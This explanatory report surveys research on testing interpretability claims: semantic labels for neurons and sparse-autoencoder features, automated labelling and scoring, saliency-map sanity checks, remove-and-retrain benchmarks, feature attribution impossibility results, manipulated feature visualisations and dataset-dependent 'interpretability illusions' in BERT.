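# Semantic labels for neurons, features and clusters in neural networks, and how well they survive testing

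## What a label on part of a neural network claims

A semantic label is a short description in words, such as "years" or "deception", of what one part of a neural network represents or does. A person or a language model writes the label after looking at inputs on which that part was active. Labels are used in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing among the possible uses of such descriptions.

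A label can sound right and still be wrong, because whoever wrote it saw only a small sample of inputs, which many different descriptions could fit. How much anyone can rely on labels therefore depends on how often they pass tests and how the plausible ones fail.

### Neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron in such a model as one of the numbers in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is one neuron's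 activation on that token, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons.

A neuron's activation is a number, such as 3.7, which is not enough by itself to tell what the neuron responds to. To find a label, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect the top-activating examples, which are the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. If all of them mention the 1980s, the obvious label is "references to the 1980s".

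The passages often have nothing evident in common. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and Feldhus and Kopf trace it to superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts, each as a weighted combination of many neurons. Every neuron then helps represent many concepts. This saves parameters, but a label for a single neuron may be true of only part of its activity.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most common attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the model's activations at one layer as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the encoder and the decoder in one line each, where x is the list of the model's activations and f is the much longer list of feature activations:

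`f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)`

`x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec`

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies ReLU, which sets every negative number to zero. For each feature above zero, the decoder multiplies the feature's direction (a column of W_dec) by its activation. It then adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that x̂ comes close to x while few features are above zero, typically fewer than 1% on any one input. A dictionary usually holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

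Sparsity is meant to push each feature towards a single concept, and many features do seem to represent one. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". But the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, and a feature can help with that without matching a concept exactly. In a defect called feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but fails to fire in some arbitrary cases, where another feature fires instead. Each feature shows a clean pattern when inspected alone. SAEs give researchers better things to label than neurons, but the labels still need checking. In this report, "component" means any neuron, feature or group of features that carries a label.

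### How language models write and score labels

Reading through 262,144 features by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to do it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source version of this three-step procedure.

The team first ran its models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. The choice of text affects how many features fire. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in a layer never fired on this sample, compared with only 1% on a text collection closer to the SAE's training data.

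In the second step, a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, writes the label. Its prompt contains 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and an instruction to describe concisely what they have in common. The tokens on which the feature fires are set between markers, and their activations are listed after each excerpt. One feature fired in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way costs about 200 dollars.

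The label a model writes depends heavily on which excerpts it sees. Paulo and colleagues found that top-activating examples alone yield concise, specific labels that describe those examples well but miss much of the feature's weaker activity. Excerpts from the whole range of activations yield labels with wider coverage, though some are too broad to be informative. On average, the labels from top examples scored worse, and they lost the most accuracy where the feature fired weakly. Scoring them only on top examples would hide this loss.

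The last step is to score the label, and three methods are common. A team at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023. A language model receives the label and some text, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the component fires on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. In detection, the scoring model only has to pick out which excerpts activate the component. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the component fires on those tokens.

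Paulo and colleagues compared the three on cost and on agreement with human raters, who used a four-point scale to judge how well 81 labels matched excerpts.

| Score | What the scoring model does | What it can overlook | Cost per 100,000 features with Llama 70B | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | Errors on inputs outside a small sample | 3,600 to 18,700 dollars | 0.60 |
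| Detection | Picks the excerpts that activate the component | Which token is responsible | 588 dollars | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the right tokens carry marks | Whether the context matters | 676 dollars | 0.69 |

Running detection and fuzzing together helps because they miss different errors. For example, a label that names a common word correctly but omits the context in which the feature fires can score well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection.

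In all three methods, a language model grades what a language model wrote. Kim and colleagues call this loop self-referential and point out that it has no external ground truth, since nobody knows the correct label for a feature that an SAE learned without supervision. Feldhus and Kopf worry that a high score in simulation may reflect the simulator's skill at pattern-matching more than the quality of the label.

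### Three claims in one label

Huang and colleagues audited the labels that GPT-4 wrote for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, one of which was "years between 2000 and 2003". Taken at face value, this label means that the neuron fires on mentions of those years and on nothing else. Most readers will also assume that the model uses the neuron when it deals with those years, and that both things are true of text nobody has examined yet. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

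The claim about firing is the easiest to measure. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction that the neuron will fire on every string that fits the label and on no others. A small test set might contain "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", which fit, and "pizza" and "$5.75", which do not. Precision is the share of fitting strings on which the neuron fires. Recall is the share of strings on which it fires that fit the label. (The two names would be swapped if the neuron were treated as a detector of years, with its firing as the prediction.) F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either is low.

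Say the neuron fires on "2000", "2001" and the price. It fires on two of the four strings that fit the label, so precision is 0.50. Two of the three strings on which it fires are years in the range, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. If we add two more prices to the test set and the neuron fires on those too, recall drops to 0.40 and F1 to 0.44, although the neuron and the label haven't changed. F1 therefore depends on the test set as well as on the neuron and the label, and almost any label will score too high on a test set without near misses. Huang and colleagues looked for both kinds of error. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each label, and they separately searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, whether or not those strings fit the label.

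A simulation score can miss errors that this procedure catches, as the same paper shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose the label is "year 2000 and 2001" for a neuron that fires only on "2000". Half of what the label predicts is false, so its precision is 0.50. The simulation test used ten passages, five top-activating and five random. The top five all contain "2000", and the label predicts them correctly. The error can lower the score only if at least one of the random five contains "2001". If a fraction n of passages in the corpus contain "2001", the chance of that is 1 − (1 − n)⁵, or roughly 5n for small n. With one such passage in a thousand, the test misses the error about 99.5% of the time, and the wrong label can get a perfect score.

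Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses. A car's speedometer encodes the car's speed, but turning its needle by hand will not make the car go faster. Similarly, a researcher may be able to read the year off a neuron's activation even though nothing later in the network depends on it. The paper also criticised a practice that resembles the loop in automated labelling. Researchers would train a probe, a separate classifier that reads a linguistic property from activations, use it to rank neurons by relevance to that property, and then evaluate the ranking with the same probe.

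Testing whether a model uses a component requires an intervention, a change to the component's activation while the model runs. Huang and colleagues describe one for the years neuron, using a task that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after Y is". The experimenter runs the model with 2000 as Y and stores the neuron's activation, then runs it with 2023 as Y but overwrites the neuron's activation with the stored value. If the model relies on the neuron for the year in this task, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not rely on the neuron for the year in this task. It could still do so in another task, but each further failure weakens that defence of the label.

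A component's effect can also be clear while its inputs are obscure. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts on which it fires have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. To find such cases, they devised an intervention score, which measures how much the probability that a scoring model assigns to a label rises when the model is given text generated with the feature turned up. Across the features they tested in one layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A low score on input-based tests therefore sometimes means that the label describes the component's inputs when it should describe its effect. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that most automated measures are still correlational rather than causal, so a typical published label score is evidence about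 when the component fires and hardly any evidence about what the model does with it.

A label also makes a claim about inputs nobody has looked at. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates from English into Spanish and must choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". One neuron controls whether the model outputs the masculine article "el". In the imagined training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron's activations equally well. More examples from the same data would not separate the two labels, but a sentence about a female doctor would. The difference matters because if the neuron tracks doctors, the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which looks like bias, whereas if it tracks men, the model is expressing a gender the sentence has already given.

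### Just-so stories

Biologists use the term "just-so story" for an explanation that fits everything already seen but has faced no further test. The term comes from Rudyard Kipling's 1902 children's book, in which the elephant has a trunk because a crocodile once pulled on a young elephant's nose. In *Just-So Stories*, a short history of the phrase, Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education finds it used as a reproach by 1918. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it famous from 1977 on.

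Gould and Lewontin (1979) made the best-known version of the argument without using the phrase. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* criticizes the habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as something that natural selection designed for a purpose. The spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics, but any dome on rounded arches leaves such gaps. The example shows that an obvious use for something is poor evidence of why it exists.

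Gould and Lewontin's main example of storytelling concerns mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. On the first occasion, the returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser degree, their own mates. On the later occasions, they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid, and he judged the results consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin agreed, but noted that the males might simply have recognised the dummy as a fake because they had met it before. Barash could have distinguished between these explanations by showing males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he did not do so.

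The follow-up resembles the trouble with labels even more closely. Another team repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found no attacks on the females at any stage. The team suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer among eastern bluebirds, so that a male could not risk driving his partner away. They declared both sets of results consistent with evolutionary theory, rather than treating their own as evidence against Barash's story. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if it cannot fail in careful study.

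Barash later answered that "just-so story" is only a rude name for a hypothesis. That is fair, since every explanation starts out untested and may turn out to be true. The criticism is deserved when researchers leave the explanation untested. Most labels are untested hypotheses when a language model has just written them, because the model has only seen 40 excerpts and produced a description that fits them. Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of the bluebird, but interpretability researchers can write new inputs at will, and they can overwrite an activation and run the same network again. They therefore have less excuse for not testing their explanations.

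### What it takes for a label to be wrong

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, applied this criticism to neural networks. They argued that the field relied on intuition where it needed falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims specific enough for some possible result to refute them. Researchers too often assumed without checking that a method reflects something real about the model, and that a few striking examples represent the whole. Leavitt and Morcos regarded intuition as the source of hypotheses and did not want to get rid of it, but they advised researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels.

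Leavitt and Morcos present two case studies: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision, and single neurons. Seeing the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can lead viewers to assume that those examples represent its general behaviour, and that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the task. Experiments had already cast doubt on the second assumption. A 2017 study had found a neuron in a text model that tracked sentiment, which became a well-known example of a neuron with a clear meaning. When other researchers removed it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. Removal is a limited test, because a network may hold the same information in several places, and because it cannot show whether the network needed such neurons while it was learning. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also cite their own experiments,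 in which they trained image networks with a penalty against neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The networks performed about as well, and sometimes better, with much less of that selectivity.

The paper illustrates what makes a claim testable with four versions of one idea. The first, "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network), is untestable because no result would count against it. The second, that such neurons exist, can be tested, but finding some proves little unless one knows how many would turn up by chance. The third, which is better, is that removing selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The fourth and strongest specifies how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs. For example, removing a neuron selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity.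 If the network relies more on patterns spread over many neurons, removing such a pattern should hurt accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

A label can be improved in the same way. Replacing "something to do with dates", which excludes almost nothing, with "years between 2000 and 2003" makes the label exclude much more, provided that someone decides what the words cover before looking at the results. Huang and colleagues note that even "between" leaves unclear whether the end points count. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron fires on a question mark, readers can't tell whether this confirms or refutes the label. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better than English for writing such descriptions.

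Once the wording is settled, the person proposing the label can list strings that should not activate the neuron. The useful ones are close to the label's boundary, such as "1999", "2004", or "2001" as a house number. They can also name the best rival label and find an input for which the two labels predict different activations, as the female doctor does for "doctor" and "male". They can state how overwriting the activation should affect the model's answer. They also need a random baseline, which is the same analysis on an untrained network or on randomly paired labels, to show how good a result chance and the data alone would produce.

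Lee and colleagues think that recent work with interventions meets the standard of Leavitt and Morcos better than heatmaps did, but they list ways in which its causal claims still escape refutation. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or affect a behaviour on some inputs but not on similar ones. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

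The wording of a label also has to stay fixed once the results are in. If a neuron labelled "years" turns out to fire on prices, a researcher might relabel it "numbers", and then "quantities" after a later batch of examples. Each new label fits everything seen so far, but it is a new hypothesis and has to be tested on inputs other than the ones that prompted the change.

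## Saliency maps that looked the same for untrained networks

Early work on image classifiers showed interpretability researchers why they need a random baseline. A saliency map is a heatmap over the input image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. If a network classifies a photograph as a junco, a small American bird, and the map highlights the bird but not the background, most viewers will conclude that the network recognised the bird. The map supports a claim about the network much as a verbal label does, and researchers often judged such maps by how they looked.

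### From gradients to heatmaps

The simplest saliency method uses the gradient. A classifier computes a score S for each possible class, and the gradient of that score with respect to the image x is

`E(x) = ∂S/∂x`

For each pixel, this is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel's value rose slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all these rates in one pass from the output back to the input.

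Guided Backpropagation changes one rule in that pass. Let R_(l+1) be the signal that reaches a ReLU from the layers above it, and f_l the ReLU's activation. The signal that continues downwards is

`R_l = R_(l+1) where f_l > 0 and R_(l+1) > 0, and 0 elsewhere`

Ordinary backpropagation applies only the first condition. The second discards every negative gradient, which makes the maps look cleaner. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, remark that these maps are more appealing to look at but not better in any clear sense.

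Several other methods build on the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a baseline, usually black, to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Grad-CAM produces coarse patches from the gradients at the last convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image). Guided Grad-CAM sharpens those patches by multiplying them by the Guided Backpropagation map.

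### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In their model-randomisation test, they replaced trained weights with random ones and computed the map for the same image again. They randomised the whole network at once, then cumulatively, layer by layer from the output down, and then one layer at a time with the others intact. One of their networks was Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Smaller networks classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

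In the data-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can only memorise these labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The team compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which are high when both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. One kept the sign of each pixel's value (whether it counted for or against the class), and the other ignored it. The third measure, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. As a check, the team compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were close to zero.

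Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the first because their maps hardly changed on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation map changed but still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence, even though the network could not distinguish new 0s from other digits.

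With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the correlation that ignored signs stayed high. The signed correlation, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps had changed, but a viewer who looked only at the shape of the highlighted area would have missed it.

In a medical example, the team used an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages in months from images of their bones. They applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained for the task and to a copy with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who saw the outlines of the bones in the first map might well take them as a sign that the network was examining the right anatomy, but the random network, which cannot estimate age, produced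 the same outlines. This is a single image, so the evidence that the failure is general comes from the systematic tests.

### Why outlines convince people

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to edge detectors, which mark sharp changes of brightness in an image. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, but its output looked much like some of the saliency maps.

A very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose it slides one 3×3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU to each result, and adds everything up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is then

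`Σ a(i+k, j+l) · w(k, l), summed over k and l from −1 to 1`

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, all nine values of a are the same, so every pixel there has the same gradient. The values of a differ from their neighbours only where the image changes, and the map therefore shows edges. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

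Methods that multiply by the input can also reproduce the picture through the multiplication itself. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so multiplying an image by anything, even random numbers, gives zero outside the digit and leaves the digit's shape visible whatever the network computes.

Viewers also know the right answer in advance. When a photograph has one bird in the middle, many of its sharpest outlines belong to the bird, so a map of outlines marks the object that the viewer already believes explains the decision. This agreement comes from the photograph, and Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias in such cases.

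### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld argue that the choice of images confounds the test. When an image contains only a digit, the digit is the correct thing to highlight. If a random network also responds to the digit, its map will look like the trained network's even if the saliency method works perfectly.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and random networks should attend to different things. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the relevant object for the trained network, and both gave visibly different maps for a random one. The evidence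 is example maps judged by eye, which is a weakness given the history of such judgments, although the tasks were designed so that they knew which object the maps should highlight. They conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that the ranking of methods almost reverses under a different test. They blurred the regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, both of which do better on the test that randomizes the weights. They did not test an edge detector, which might also do well on photographs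 with a single central object.

They give two reasons for the conflict. The first is that SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, which is close to zero when the maps are unrelated noise. A method that outputs noise therefore gets an excellent score for sensitivity to the network, and gradients in deep networks are rather noisy. The second is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the computation in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Areas of an image that strongly activate the intact lower layers will probably still contribute most to the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising a layer can remain strongly correlated.

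This second argument hardly applies to the bone X-ray, where every layer had random weights. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the network should change the explanation, but they object to ranking methods by the size of that change. They recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has an effect.

### Removing the pixels that supposedly matter

A map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels, so a method that passes the randomisation test also needs a different kind of test. One option is to delete the highlighted pixels and check whether the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall simply because a photograph full of grey patches is unlike anything in the training data.

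Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by retraining, a procedure they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method had found the pixels that carry the information, the new networks should do badly. The study used three photo datasets and five networks per condition.

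With 90% of pixels removed at random, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.68% on intact ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%, so most of that drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level of removal and on all three datasets, and no better than a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests, so passing them does not show that a method can identify the pixels that matter.

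SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed random removal. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared values, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared values. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did no better than random removal.

One problem with ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one under study. Also, if several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may stay high until all of them are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels can reveal the class, as a bird-shaped hole would. Smooth maps may also have an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly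 better than the paper's own method in a ROAR test on small photographs, but that the paper's method caught up once its maps were smoothed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later identified a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD.

The replacement for a removed pixel matters just as much when nobody retrains the network. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches of each scan in order of supposed importance and averaged the network's confidence across the removals. A low average means that confidence fell early, as it should if the patches removed first were the important ones.

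| What happens to a removed patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Turns white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Takes the scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Drops out of the network's computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods look no better than chance, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse. When the network ignores the removed patches, all three do much better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider ignoring the patches the soundest option, because black patches lie far outside the range of real scans and probably disrupt the network wherever they appear. The order of the top two methods also changes with the replacement, and changes again if only the first 30% of removals are counted. The network was right on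 only 57% of 116 test scans, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks, but the study shows that a claim of faithfulness should specify how it was tested.

Established saliency methods can still score worse than a random baseline. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) includes a random ranking in a benchmark of its own saliency methods. On a removal-based score called selectivity, where lower is better, the random ranking got 3.57, compared with 4.84 for Integrated Gradients and 5.96 for Grad-CAM++. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation tests eight years earlier but is still used as a comparison, got 3.28.

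### What an importance score leaves open

Better tests may not be enough, because some popular methods discard the information that their users want. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives importance scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. A linear method treats each input separately if the model does. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP, which is widely used, averages the effect of adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

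The problem arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual input is 10, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 4 at the actual input. The first model's output rises steadily between those points. The second's rises to 5 when the input is 9, then falls to 4 at 10 and keeps falling. Completeness requires a score of 4 for both, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell which model they have, even though raising the input slightly above 10 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

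The general theorem treats the user as someone running a test for a certain behaviour, such as whether the output rises with a given input. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when it is absent. For any test that relies only on a complete and linear method,

`specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity`

Guessing by coin flip achieves equality in the theorem's bound. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a rich class that includes neural networks of reasonable size, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood being tested. It doesn't apply to linear models. Plain gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes.

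This is a worst-case result, so the methods might still work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on two practical questions: whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and whether the output depends on an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing on both. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The paper's alternative is to state the question exactly and then run the model many times with the input changed.

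*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every such method makes assumptions, such as what it means for an input to be absent, and that an importance score means little unless its user states those assumptions.

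### Pictures of what a component detects

Feature visualisation comes much closer to giving a label than saliency maps do, because it concerns a component's behaviour in general rather than a network's decision about one image. "Feature" here has an older and looser sense than in sparse autoencoders. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. If the final image is full of feathers, they conclude that the neuron detects feathers.

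Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to a network can make these pictures show anything. They took a neuron that responds to feathers and one that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images generated during visualisation. They used the classifier to switch a new neuron between the two, so that it responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. With such circuits, they could shuffle the visualisations of an entire layer or replace them with the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second technique, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 neurons in a layer of another network nearly the same visualisation with no loss of accuracy.

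Geirhos and colleagues also examined Inception-V1, an ordinary network with no deliberate traps. They chose neurons in its last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class. If a visualisation for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The team scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Visualisations scored near 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, where a "cat" visualisation resembled cats about as much as it resembled aeroplanes, and the score rose only in the last third. Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to simple textures, but the mismatch extends into layers that supposedly detect parts of objects.

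The paper's theoretical part explains why a better visualisation of the same kind would not solve the problem. A visualisation finds the input that activates a neuron most, but very little can be inferred about the rest of a function from its highest point. Even someone who knew the exact highest and lowest points could not guarantee a correct prediction of whether the activation on a new image would be nearer the top or the bottom. A guarantee requires strong prior knowledge, for instance that the function is a straight line in one variable. Geirhos and colleagues still consider visualisations useful for forming hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm one and recommend looking at real images alongside them.

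Top-activating examples are real inputs, so they avoid the problem with synthetic images, but they too come from the top of the activation range. Consistent with this, Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from them do worst where a feature fires weakly. Someone who checks a label against those examples is also in much the same position as the viewer of the bird, because the passages mention the 1980s and the photograph contains a bird whatever the network has learned. Looking right is therefore no evidence for a label until the same procedure has produced labels that look worse or score lower on an untrained network. Researchers have since made this comparison for language models, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies to it as well. A component of an untrained network may really fire on one particular word, and its label would then correctly describe when it fires without being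 evidence of anything learned in training.

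## BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

A neuron's top-activating examples also depend on which collection of text a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google searched four collections for the same neurons and found that many of the neurons seemed to mean something different in each. They called this an "interpretability illusion", in which a component seems to have a simple meaning that further testing does not support.

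### One neuron, three meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns text into lists of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classifying sentences. The study represents each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a special marker before the first word. This list is the sentence's embedding, and similar sentences tend to have similar embeddings. The study counts each of the 768 numbers as a neuron, although they are the outputs of a whole layer and not values inside a feed-forward block.

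The four collections held 624,712 sentences in all. One contained questions from the website Quora, two came from Wikipedia, and the fourth came from online novels.

On the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on sentences asking what a song means, including ones about Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The obvious label is "questions about the meaning of songs". On one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. On the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A label based on any one collection would fit that collection's examples well, so someone who searched only that collection would have no reason to doubt it.

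### How often annotators saw a pattern

To find out how common this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of them shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top-activating examples or a random selection.

The team also tested combinations of neurons. They chose a random direction v, which is a list of 768 weights, and ranked each sentence x by

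`v · x = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈`

A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
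| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns in the top examples are real, since random selections of examples seldom had one and annotators disagreed more about those selections. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. BERT is unlikely to use a random mixture of 768 neurons as a unit, so a clear pattern in the top ten examples is very weak evidence that it uses a neuron as one.

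The patterns also changed from one collection to another. After merging descriptions that meant the same thing, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, compared with the one pattern a neuron would have if its meaning were the same everywhere.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. The first is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from using only its embedding, so the datasets occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space.

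In a simplified two-dimensional example, the neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate, the Quora questions lie around height 0, and the sentences from novels lie around height 10. The rightmost question and the rightmost sentence from a novel can have the same activation and still be about ten units apart vertically, a distance that the neuron does not measure. BERT has 767 other coordinates in which they can differ.

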